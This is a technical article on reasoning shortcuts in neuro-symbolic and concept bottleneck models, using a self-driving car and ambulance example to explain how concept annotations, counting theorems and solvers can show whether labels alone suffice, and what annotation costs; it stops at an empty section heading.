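# Concept-Level Supervision Against Shortcut Learning in High-Stakes Model Verification

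## How a model can be right for the wrong reasons

In concept-level supervision, people record the answer a machine-learning model should give for each input and the facts that answer depends on, then use both to train and test the model. The method is one response to shortcut learning, in which a model reaches correct answers in a way its designers did not intend. This matters most where a wrong answer can hurt someone, as in driving or medicine, and where someone has to vouch for the model before it is used.

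*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example, a self-driving car that must decide from a camera image whether to stop or go. The designers fix the traffic rule in advance, so that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network outputs which of the two are in the image, and the rule uses that output to determine whether the car stops. Suppose the network's "red light" output switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, while its "pedestrian" output never switches on.

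| In the image | Network's output | Decision under the rule | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop |

Every row comes out right, so no training image counts against this network, however many images there are.

The same network could be used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. The ambulance's rule is sensible, and the network already had this fault in the car, but the car's rule could not expose it.

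### The parts of the model

A *concept* is a human-understandable property of an input, such as "pedestrian present", from which the answer should follow. The *label* is the answer, such as "stop" or a disease grade. The *concept extractor* is the part of the model that maps the raw image to concepts, and the *decision layer* (many papers call it the inference layer) computes the label from them.

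In practice the extractor outputs probabilities, and a label's probability is the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an image for which the extractor assigns 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". The extractor treats the two as independent, so the chance that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and "stop" gets a probability of 0.92. An extractor that assigns 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian" also gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. Training on labels adjusts the network using only the label's probability, so it can't distinguish between the two extractors.

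One of the two families of model with this structure is the *concept bottleneck model*, in which the decision layer is usually learned from data. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the family in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and built one that grades knee arthritis. The extractor predicts ten clinical findings from an x-ray, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a small second network predicts the grade from those findings. Radiologists had recorded the findings for the training images, so each example had concept labels as well as a grade.

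The car belongs to the other family, *neuro-symbolic predictors*, in which the extractor is a neural network and the decision layer applies or enforces logical rules that the designers supply. Designers usually train these models on labels alone and expect the rules to make the extractor learn the intended concepts, but the car example shows that it may not learn them.

### Shortcuts in the input and shortcuts in the reasoning

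The word "shortcut" covers two faults that need different repairs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts broadly as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. The familiar kind relies on a misleading feature of the input. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how a classifier may use the hospital code that scanners often print on chest x-rays and ignore the lungs.

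A model can use the hospital an image came from to help predict the diagnosis, because hospitals have different patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 34.2% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from another, so an image's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. When the researchers removed this misleading correlation by resampling the two sources to the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well at a third hospital system as on its own test images.

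A *reasoning shortcut*, by contrast, can arise even when the data are balanced, as they are in the table above, which contains every combination of pedestrian and red light. The ambiguity comes from the rule, because its "or" gives the same result when the two concepts are swapped.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether trained models learn reasoning shortcuts in practice. Their first task was to label three bits by whether the number of ones is odd, so each label applies to four of the eight possible inputs. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor on all eight inputs until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these models had learned a reasoning shortcut. On a second task, adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut, depending on the kind of predictor, even though the training set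 included every pair of digits.

However, when the same researchers built the extractor so that it had to process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. So complete data can be enough if the architecture is restrictive. But the digits arrive as separate images, whereas a pedestrian and a traffic light share one camera frame, and separating them correctly is a large part of the original problem. The shortcuts also returned, despite the restriction, when the training set held only 16 of the 100 digit pairs.

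### A precise definition

The 2023 definition has two conditions. Write x for the input, y for its label, C for the predicted concepts and G for the true ones. Training tries to maximise the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples, which is the log-likelihood of the labels. A model has taken a reasoning shortcut if

- its log-likelihood on the training labels is as high as any setting of its parameters can reach, and
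- its concept distribution p(C | x) does not match the true one, p(G | x).

The first condition excludes models that perform poorly but would improve with more data or longer training. A model at the maximum likelihood cannot increase it any further. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses the same definition and points out that standard gradient-based training cannot escape such a solution. Real training runs rarely reach the exact maximum, so experimenters use a cut-off, which was a likelihood of 0.95 in the experiment with the bits.

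According to the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues, a model can be right for the wrong reasons whenever the decision layer maps two or more concept combinations to the same label and the extractor is flexible enough to use the wrong one. Even unlimited data does not remove this possibility. Before training, designers can count the wrong solutions that a rule allows, as the next section explains.

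The discussion so far takes the rule as given. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the idea to models that also learn the decision layer, which gives them more ways to go wrong. In their example, a model must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A model can reduce each digit to 0 (even) or 1 (odd), subtract the second value from the first, and be right on every training pair. For a 4 followed by a 7, however, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer. That pair is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs systematically from the training data. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut, because the model has learned wrong concepts and a wrong rule that together produce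 the right answers in training.

Learned decision layers have another weakness, called *leakage*. The predicted value of a concept can carry information beyond the concept's meaning, for instance in the exact size of a probability. If the decision layer uses this extra information to predict the label, the prediction is no longer based only on the concepts the model displays.

### What this means for someone checking the model

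The usual check is to measure accuracy on held-back labelled images. This can catch an input shortcut if those images come from somewhere else, such as another hospital. But it misses a pure reasoning shortcut like the car's, because the faulty extractor and the correct one lead to the same label on every image as long as the rule stays the same. More test images would not help, so the checker has to change the rule or look at the concepts.

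The 2026 survey acknowledges that this effort is not worthwhile for some uses, because a reasoning shortcut does no damage if users need only accurate labels that comply with the rule under the conditions of training. That seems right, but it describes few high-stakes systems, since operators change rules, move components into new products and add new cases. In the survey's example, engineers later teach the car about stop signs, which also mean "stop", and its extractor then lumps them in with red lights too.

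When a model is right for the wrong reasons, its explanations are immediately wrong. For example, an investigator who asks why a car stopped for a pedestrian would find that the recorded reason was a red light that didn't exist.

Shortcut learning could do the most damage in formal verification, which uses automated reasoning to prove that a model satisfies a written requirement, for example that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so in neuro-symbolic verification a trained network supplies the definition. If that network's "pedestrian" output tracks something else, a valid proof may not show that the car stops for pedestrians. People also trust a proof more than a test score, which makes the error harder to correct.

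None of this shows that a given model has learned a reasoning shortcut. A model may learn the intended concepts even when the labels are also consistent with others, and according to the survey, it is difficult to gauge how often reasoning shortcuts occur in real applications. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, though one of these uses real driving scenes. Still, a verifier who has only label accuracy cannot tell whether a model has learned the intended concepts.

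### Annotating the concepts

The direct remedy is *concept supervision*, which trains the model to match concept annotations as well as labels. A *concept annotation* records the true value of a concept for one input, usually as judged by a person. Training adds a penalty for every annotated concept the extractor gets wrong, so the car's network is now penalized for outputting "red light" at a pedestrian, even though "stop" was correct. The checker can also test against the same annotations.

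In principle this settles the matter. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the annotations cover every concept on every possible combination, exactly one deterministic assignment of concepts fits them all, and it is the true one. (The proof assumes that the input always determines its concepts, which a pedestrian hidden behind a van would violate.)

The first weakness is the cost of labeling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists the need for concept labels on every image as a drawback of the standard method. The knee study has ten findings recorded for each of 36,369 x-rays, or more than 360,000 values, and reading the x-rays requires a radiologist.

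The other weakness is that the annotations are almost never complete. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. BDD-OIA, the set of real driving scenes used in the 2023 study, has 21 such concepts, or about 2.1 million combinations. Many of these cannot occur (a clear road has no obstacle on it, for example), but annotating the rest one by one would be impractical. According to the survey, a flexible enough extractor can fit the annotated combinations and get the others wrong.

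High accuracy on the annotated concepts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Koh and colleagues note that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well on its concepts if the validation set is skewed. For instance, an extractor could predict "bone spur" from a hospital's mark, which is the same input shortcut at an earlier step. A learned decision layer could also combine correct concepts incorrectly.

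In the car example, even a small gap in the concept labels is enough to cause this failure. Suppose annotators label many frames with only a pedestrian and many with only a red light, but none with both. The extractor learns to tell the two apart, but for a frame with both, its only supervision is the label "stop", which "red light, no pedestrian" satisfies. The car still stops correctly, but the ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights, doesn't stop for someone on the crossing because the extractor reports no pedestrian.

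## Working out whether labels alone are enough

Before training a network, designers can find out whether labels could be enough, because the answer depends mainly on the rule and on which situations the training data contain. They count the ways a network could misread the concepts and still give every training image its correct label. If there are none, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. Otherwise, the designers need something more, such as concept annotations.

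### The counting theorem

The theorem behind this test comes from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. Let g be a true combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β be the decision layer, so that β(g) is the correct label for g. A map α describes an extractor: for each true combination g, it gives the combination α(g) that the extractor outputs. The intended map has α(g) = g throughout. A map fits the labels if

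β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of maps that pass equals the number of deterministic extractors (those that always output one definite combination) with the highest possible likelihood. The intended map always passes, and any other map that passes is a reasoning shortcut.

Papers differ on whether to include the intended map in the count. The 2023 paper includes it, so the ideal count is 1, while the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues subtracts it, which makes the ideal 0. The survey still gives "greater than 1" as the sign of a problem, which looks like a leftover from the older convention. The counts below include the intended map.

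The theorem assumes that the input determines its concepts and that the rule gives each combination of concepts exactly one correct label. The 2023 paper shows that if the rule allows both "stop" and "turn left" in the same situation, there can be best-fitting solutions unrelated to any map in the count. The survey adds the condition that the label must depend on the image only through the listed concepts. If the recorded drivers also stopped for cyclists but the designers have no "cyclist" concept, the count describes a different task from the one in the data.

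A map also treats all images of the same combination alike. A real extractor might instead recognise pedestrians by day but mistake them for red lights at night, which makes it a mixture of maps. Any mixture of two fitting maps also fits, so a count of 2 already implies infinitely many shortcuts, although some architectures can't represent all of them. For example, if an extractor treats the concepts as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5 for an image of a pedestrian, "neither" gets a probability of 0.25 and "stop" gets only 0.75.

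According to the survey, a count of 1 also rules out the mixtures, provided that spreading probability over combinations with different labels never makes the decision layer more certain of a label. The usual probabilistic decision layers meet this condition. Models that learn their decision layer need a wider count, because the rule they learn can also be wrong.

### Counting by hand for the car

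The car's rule has four combinations: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. A map can send each combination to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. Suppose the training images include all four. "Neither" is the only combination that means "go", so a map that fits the labels must send it to itself. The other three all mean "stop", so a fitting map can send each of them to any of those three. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. The faulty network in the car example is the shortcut that sends all three "stop" combinations to "red light only".

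Now suppose annotators record both concepts for the images that show only a red light. The map must send that combination to itself, so one factor of 3 becomes 1, leaving 9 maps. Annotating two of the "stop" combinations leaves 3 maps, and annotating all three leaves only the intended one.

Annotators could instead record a single concept, "pedestrian", on every image. "Red light only" must then map to itself, because it is the only "stop" combination without a pedestrian. "Pedestrian only" and "both" can each map to either of the two combinations with a pedestrian, so 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps fit.

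The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the remaining maps are. The ambulance provides a way to compare them because, in an emergency, it stops only if the extractor reports a pedestrian. The last column of the table shows how many maps would make it drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian.

| What training uses | Maps that fit | Maps that fail in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, all four combinations seen | 27 | 15 |
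| Labels, but no image with both | 36 | 24 |
| Labels, one "stop" combination annotated | 9 | 3 or 5 |
| Labels, two "stop" combinations annotated | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Labels, all three annotated | 1 | 0 |
| Labels, "red light" annotated everywhere | 4 | 2 |
| Labels, "pedestrian" annotated everywhere | 4 | 0 |
| Labels, each concept read from its own part of the image | 1 | 0 |

Annotating "pedestrian" everywhere leaves three shortcuts, all harmless in the ambulance because the extractor misreads red lights only when a pedestrian is also present. Annotating "red light" everywhere takes as many annotations and leaves as many maps, but half of them are dangerous. So it's worth listing the surviving maps as well as counting them.

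The last row needs no annotations. Suppose one part of the network sees only the region where a pedestrian would be, and another sees only the traffic light. Each part has four possible maps (correct, inverted, always yes, always no), which gives 16 combined maps. The car must go when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so both parts must output "no" in that case. When only a pedestrian is present, the light part still outputs "no", so the pedestrian part must output "yes" for the car to stop. The same reasoning applies to a red light on its own, so only the intended map remains. This is why separate processing removed the shortcuts in the 2023 experiments with bits and digits.

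A second rule can also reduce the count. If designers train the same extractor on the labels of both the car and the ambulance, a map has to fit both sets, and 4 maps do. The same 4 remain when annotators mark every pedestrian, since the ambulance's "stop" labels already show where the pedestrians are. Marconato and colleagues tried this in 2023 with handwritten digits, training models to predict a sum, a product, or both. They measured how well the models recognized the digits by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Models trained only on sums scored about 0, and models trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, depending on the kind of predictor. All three kinds of predictor scored above 98 when trained on both tasks.

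### What annotations remove in general

If M combinations share a label and all of them occur in training, a map can send each one to any of the M, which contributes a factor of M^M to the number of fitting maps. The car's rule gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27, which matches the hand count. The survey also describes a version with a third concept, "green light", where the car may go only if the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. One combination then means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit, about 30,000 times as many as with two concepts.

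For annotations, the 2023 paper has a separate result, its Proposition 5. Suppose annotators record a set I of the concepts for a set S of the combinations. To match the annotations, a map must satisfy

αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every g in S and every concept i in I,

where αᵢ(g) is the value the extractor gives to concept i. The proposition counts the maps that meet this condition and ignores the labels. For a model trained on both, a map has to satisfy this condition and the earlier one about labels.

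Combining them gives a formula when the annotations cover all the concepts of a combination. If M combinations share a label and annotators cover m of those combinations, the factor for that label falls from M^M to M^(M−m). In the car example this is 3^(3−m), which gives the 27, 9, 3 and 1 above for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The formula equals 1 only when m equals M (or when the label has a single combination). With one combination left out, M maps still fit, so in the three-concept version a designer could annotate six of the seven "stop" combinations and still have six shortcuts. Each would misread only the missing combination, like the extractor that had no annotated frames with both a pedestrian and a red light. Annotating more images of the same combination doesn't change the count. Ten thousand annotated frames with only a pedestrian rule out the same maps as one such frame, although a real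 network would need many of them to learn the concept.

That is the worst case. Networks often generalise from one combination to another, and the theorem assumes nothing about how likely this is, but it would be risky to rely on such generalisation. In the 2023 experiment with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, the researchers added some concept annotations when training three kinds of predictor that already processed the digits separately. The label F1 scores were between 85 and 99, but the concept F1 scores were 0.1, 0.2 and 21.5.

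### Counting with a solver

Nobody can list the maps for a realistic rule by hand. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces countrss, a tool that turns the problem into counting the solutions of a logical formula. This task is called model counting, and good solvers for it already exist.

The tool represents a map as a grid of yes-or-no variables. Each variable stands for a statement such as "the true value 'yes' of 'pedestrian' becomes the predicted value 'yes' of 'red light'". A smaller grid records which true concepts affect which outputs. The formula then requires that

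- the two grids agree,
- each true value becomes exactly one predicted value,
- the predicted concepts for each training combination follow from the grid, and
- the rule gives the correct label when applied to those predictions.

Each solution of the formula is one fitting map. The solver can count these maps exactly, or approximately for larger tasks. Designers can add conditions to represent concept annotations or a particular architecture, which lets them compare plans without training a model.

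The grid makes the problem manageable by leaving out most maps. It describes what happens to each concept's values, whereas a general map can treat every combination of values differently. By default, countrss also requires each true concept to affect only one output. A stricter, optional setting pairs each output with exactly one true concept. For three yes-or-no concepts, this setting allows 6 pairings and 4 ways of translating the values in each pair, or 6 × 4³ = 384 maps. Without restrictions, there would be 8⁸, or about 16.8 million.

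Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two rules that take three bits as input. AND gives "yes" when all three bits are 1, and XOR gives "yes" when an odd number of them are 1.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 if the label is "yes", 336 if "no" | 192 |

These figures match the strictest setting. For AND with full data, each bit must keep its value but the three bits can trade places, which gives 6 maps. For XOR, the model can also invert any two of the bits, since that doesn't change whether the number of ones is odd or even. There are four ways to invert none or two of the three bits, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 maps. The paper calls all of these maps shortcuts, but each total includes the intended map, so there are only 5 and 23 shortcuts, respectively.

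For a single example, the 384 maps divide evenly among the eight possible outputs, 48 for each. Four of the outputs give the correct XOR label, so one labelled example excludes half of the maps. AND is true for only one output, so an example excludes seven eighths of the maps if its label is true and one eighth if its label is false.

The paper concludes from the full-data figures that XOR is more ambiguous than AND, but this depends on the strict setting's restriction on maps. With all maps allowed, the M^M formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543 for AND and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for XOR, which makes AND more ambiguous. Seven of AND's combinations share a label, and a flexible extractor can merge them in any way, which the strict setting does not allow.

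The same thing happens in the car example, where only two maps fit the rule under the strict setting, the intended one and one that swaps pedestrians with red lights. The count leaves out the example's faulty network, because its "red light" output responds to two true concepts at once. A designer who ran the tool in this setting would learn that a shortcut exists but would miss the one that the literature uses as its standard warning. How far the designer can trust a low count depends on the reasons for believing that the real network obeys the restriction.

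Trained models seem to reach the solutions that the count predicts. The same team trained a neuro-symbolic predictor called DeepProbLog on XOR with four bits and no concept annotations. Over five runs, it got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits, with little variation between runs. We would expect this result if a typical run inverted two of the four bits. There are eight ways to invert an even number of four bits, and six of them invert exactly two. Five runs on a toy problem are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the theory that the labels did not favor the intended solution.

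A more basic obstacle for driving is that countrss may not apply. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, it works on every task in their suite except BDD-OIA, the one with real dashcam images, because that task doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, which the tool requires. The 2026 survey, which shares several authors with their paper, says that BDD-OIA does meet them. It seems safer to assume that it doesn't, since real streets contain hidden pedestrians and unreadable lights.

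### Proving that no shortcut exists

A designer may only need to know whether any shortcuts exist, not how many. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, treat this as a puzzle like sudoku. Each group of inputs that the network treats alike is an empty cell, the possible concept values are what can go into it, and every labelled example is a constraint. According to the survey, they found that the task is learnable only if the puzzle has a unique solution. If it has several, the concept error that remains even with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. For example, the four maps left after annotating "pedestrian" everywhere disagree about red lights but never about pedestrians.

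Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, built a procedure that can certify that the intended map is the only one that satisfies the constraints. It first checks that the intended map satisfies them all, then excludes that map and uses a logic solver to search for another. If the solver finds one, the designer has a concrete shortcut to inspect. If the solver proves that none exists, the procedure returns "shortcut-free".

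Deciding whether labels alone are enough is easier than counting shortcuts, though still hard in the worst case. Anyone can quickly check a proposed shortcut, but proving that none exists may mean searching an enormous space. Certification is coNP-complete, while counting is #P-complete. In practice, the paper's solver took about half a second on tasks with 21 network outputs, although it stopped once it had found 10,000 maps.

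The certificate has an important gap: in its standard form, the procedure only considers one-to-one maps, in which no two outputs share a meaning. One of the benchmark tasks shows why this matters. The digits run from 0 to 4, and the training data contain four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meaning of 0 and 1. The other two leave three possibilities:

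| Digit in the image | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both shortcuts give two different digits the same reading (A reads 2 and 4 as 3, and B reads 1 and 3 as 1). The one-to-one version excludes them and certifies the task, but a network trained on these labels could learn either. Takemura and colleagues' own results for this task show 0 shortcuts among one-to-one maps and 2 without the restriction, which contradicts their argument that the restriction makes no difference to whether a task is found free of shortcuts. The car's faulty network also merges concepts. The procedure can run without the restriction, and for a safety case it should. Two of the eight benchmark tasks passed with the restriction, and none passed without it.

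In this example, one extra training pair (two images of a 2, with the label 4) excludes both shortcuts, because A would predict 6 and B would predict 8. So a designer who finds a shortcut can sometimes remove it by collecting another labelled example, without annotating any concepts.

A quick check for two concepts that can trade places, like the pedestrian and the red light, cannot replace the solver. Takemura and colleagues proved that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample has three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints only require each symbol to be followed by the next in a cycle. Swapping any two symbols breaks the cycle, so the constraints pass the check. Yet a network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 satisfies every constraint.

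When the procedure finds shortcuts, a second algorithm removes them by fixing the meaning of one output at a time, which is a form of concept annotation. This can take few steps. Suppose there are four digits, 0 to 3, and the only training sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one maps fit these sums. Once an annotator confirms which images show 0, only two maps remain, and confirming the 1s leaves the intended map. In general, with k shortcuts and r possible concept values, an annotator has to answer at least log(k + 1)/log(r) such questions, rounded up, and at most one for each output on which the fitting maps disagree.

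Annotations are more useful here than in the car example because each map in this framework gives an output the same meaning everywhere. An annotation of a digit therefore applies to every image of that digit, whatever is next to it. This isn't guaranteed for a flexible extractor that looks at the whole camera frame, so a designer who used these bounds to plan annotations for such an extractor would probably collect too few.

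The driving result is less encouraging, even within this framework. For BDD-OIA, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, and the repair algorithm had to fix the meanings of all 21 outputs, which amounts to annotating every concept. But the researchers represented the task with only a handful of made-up examples. More examples can only remove maps, so the full dataset may allow fewer shortcuts. On a synthetic version of the same task, the algorithm failed to remove all the shortcuts in 100 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions, under which fixing all 21 outputs should leave only the intended map. The discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the driving figures.

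### When labels are provably sufficient

The counts describe models that fit the training distribution perfectly. The survey covers two results from statistical learning theory on how large the error in the concepts can be when the error in the labels is small.

Yang and colleagues (2024) use *knowledge complexity* to measure how much a rule reveals about the concepts. They count the concept combinations that each label rules out and average the counts over the labels in the data. In the car example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the images have each label, the knowledge complexity is 2. The maximum is one less than the number of combinations, here 3, and a rule reaches it only if each label in the data allows only one combination.

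They proved that below the maximum, some extractor has no label error but unlimited concept error. A single combination can make the concept error unlimited, because the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true concepts and becomes infinite when the extractor is completely certain of a wrong answer. The practical conclusion is the same as for the counting theorem. In BDD-OIA, for instance, the labels are four yes-or-no actions, so the 2.1 million concept combinations share at most 16 labels, which don't give a flexible extractor enough information.

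Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained a positive result by restricting the extractor so that the same classifier reads each of the k pieces of the input separately, such as k images of digits. The rule is *k-unambiguous* if changing all k pieces from one shared value to another always changes the label. Adding two digits meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. XOR of two bits does not, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1, and a classifier that inverts every bit still gets every label right.

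For a k-unambiguous rule, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k. For example, if a classifier that adds two digits always reads 3 as 5, it gives a pair of 3s the sum 10 instead of 6, so the mistake shows up as a label error. If it misreads a 3 this way only with probability p, it misreads both digits of such a pair with probability of about p². A label error of 1% could therefore coexist with a concept error of around 10%, and the guarantee gets weaker as k grows. The number of training examples needed for a concept error of ε also grows roughly as 1/ε^k.

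The argument requires training examples in which the same value appears twice. The task with digits from 0 to 4 also uses addition, but its training data contain no pairs of 2s, 3s or 4s, and it has two shortcuts.

Few high-stakes systems fit this setting. The car's "or" rule would satisfy the condition, since "neither" means "go" and "both" means "stop". But the theorem also requires a single classifier that processes each piece separately, and a pedestrian and a traffic light are different kinds of object in the same frame. According to the survey, extending the guarantee to more general extractors is an open problem.

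## Choosing what to annotate and what it costs

When a model can fit the labels by using shortcuts, the direct remedy is to pay people to annotate concepts. Papers on reasoning shortcuts mostly count the annotations needed, but anyone planning a project also needs an estimate in hours and money. An hour of a radiologist's time costs far more than an hour from a crowd worker, who does small paid tasks online.

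### Estimating the bill

The cost of an annotation project is roughly

images × concepts per image × annotators per judgment × time per judgment × hourly pay,

plus the fixed cost of writing instructions and training the annotators. A judgment here is one person's answer to one question about one image, such as "Is there a pedestrian?"

The driving dataset BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images and 21 yes-or-no concepts, so annotating every concept once in every image takes 337,722 judgments. The dataset already includes these annotations, but a team with its own similar images would have to pay for them. The table gives estimated costs for this job and for annotating ten findings on 36,369 knee x-rays from the study by Koh and colleagues. The times and pay rates are all assumptions, which a real project should replace with figures from a small trial.

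| Job | Judgments | Assumed time each | Assumed hourly pay | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, one crowd worker per judgment | 337,722 | 3 seconds | $15 | 281 | $4,200 |
| Driving, three crowd workers per judgment | 1,013,166 | 3 seconds | $15 | 844 | $12,700 |
| Knee x-rays, one radiologist per judgment | 363,690 | 10 seconds | $150 | 1,010 | $152,000 |

With one person per judgment, the two jobs are almost the same size, but under these assumptions annotating the x-rays costs 36 times as much. If the radiologists worked twice as fast, it would cost 18 times as much. The cost therefore depends heavily on which concepts need an expert.

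Testing requires more annotation, because a checker needs annotated images that the model has not trained on. BDD-OIA has about 2,000 images for validation and 4,500 for testing, which would add 136,500 judgments, an increase of 40%.

Even fully annotated, 16,082 images can cover less than 0.8% of the roughly 2.1 million combinations of the 21 concepts. Annotating one image of every combination would cost about $550,000 at the assumed crowd rates. A carmaker could afford that but couldn't find all the images, because many combinations are rare and others are impossible.

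Annotators can skip questions whose answers follow from the label or from other answers. Under the car's rule, "go" means there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so annotators can skip every "go" image. In BDD-OIA, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle on it, so an annotator who has answered the questions about obstacles doesn't need to answer the one about the road. This saves 16,082 judgments. These savings depend on the labels and the other answers being right.

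### Mistakes and disagreement

Annotators make mistakes, so projects often ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose each annotator is wrong 5% of the time (again an assumed figure) and their mistakes are independent. One annotator per judgment would leave about 16,900 wrong values in the driving data. With three, the majority is wrong only if at least two are, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725 and leaves about 2,400 wrong values.

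Asking two people, and a third only when they disagree, costs less than always asking three. The final answers are the same, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. Two annotators with 5% error rates disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of judgments, so a judgment needs 2.095 answers on average instead of 3. The driving job would then cost about $8,800 instead of $12,700.

A team can use the same formula in reverse to estimate its annotators' error rate. If two people answer the same sample of questions and disagree on 9.5% of them, each is probably wrong about 5% of the time.

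For rare concepts, the percentage of agreement is misleading. If pedestrians appear in 10% of images, two people who answered at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Annotators who agree on 95% of these images have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

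Experts disagree as well, sometimes about whether a finding is there at all. Four radiologists read each lung scan in the public LIDC-IDRI collection, and each saw the others' anonymous marks before giving a final opinion. Of the 2,669 nodules of 3 millimetres or more that at least one radiologist marked, all four marked only 928. More votes would not settle such cases, because the radiologists differ over what counts as a nodule. A project can tighten the definition or record the split vote. If it stores only the majority answer, the model will learn to give confident answers on cases where the experts disagreed.

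Repeat annotation also doesn't help when all the annotators make the same mistake, for instance because the instructions were unclear. BDD-OIA seems to have this problem. Its rules allow a left turn only if there is a left lane, a green light for turning left or other traffic to follow. Yet in many images labelled as allowing a left turn, the necessary concepts are annotated as absent. A team can find such conflicts without paying for more annotation, by applying the rule to the annotations and comparing the result with the label. A conflict means that at least one of the annotation, the label and the rule is wrong.

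### Annotating images or classes

Annotators can describe each image or each class. Koh and colleagues also tested their models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as the color of a wing. Answers for individual photographs were noisy, so the researchers gave every photograph of a species the majority answer for each concept. If one black-winged crow had been marked as brown-winged, the vote corrected it.

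A team starting from scratch could ask an ornithologist to describe the species directly. That takes 200 × 112 = 22,400 judgments, 98% fewer than the alternative of about 1.3 million.

Giving every photograph of a species the same annotations introduces a new kind of error. Males, females and young birds of one species can look different, and a wing may be hidden behind a branch. The annotation then describes something that is not in the photograph, and training penalizes the model for correctly predicting what the photograph shows.

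More seriously for shortcut learning, concept annotations assigned by class add no information about an image beyond its label. A network could identify a seabird's species from the water behind it, then give the right wing color without looking at the wing. Its concept accuracy would be excellent on any test set annotated the same way.

Annotation by class doesn't make sense for the car, since the "stop" class includes images with a pedestrian, a red light or both. The class label is the same in all three cases, so someone has to look at each image. A reasonable compromise is to annotate concepts by class if they never vary within a class, and by image if they do.

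### Annotating only the concepts that matter

Some confusions between concepts are harmless. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues point out that a car may not need to identify the type of obstacle on the road, but it must distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. They recommend annotating the high-stakes concepts directly.

To find these concepts, designers can list the rules that the extractor might later be used with and look for combinations that share a label now but would not under another rule. For the car and the ambulance, the concept to annotate is "pedestrian" because, as the previous section showed, annotating it on every image removes every dangerous map, while annotating "red light" does not.

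In BDD-OIA, a team might choose to annotate only the concepts for people, riders and red lights. This takes 48,246 judgments, one seventh of the number needed to annotate every concept. The money saved could pay for repeat annotation of the same three concepts, or for more images of rare situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light.

The weakness of this approach is that designers have to foresee how the model will be used. If someone later reuses the extractor to decide how much room to leave when overtaking, the type of obstacle matters after all. It helps to record which concepts nobody annotated, so that later users know not to rely on them.

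### Asking about the most uncertain concepts

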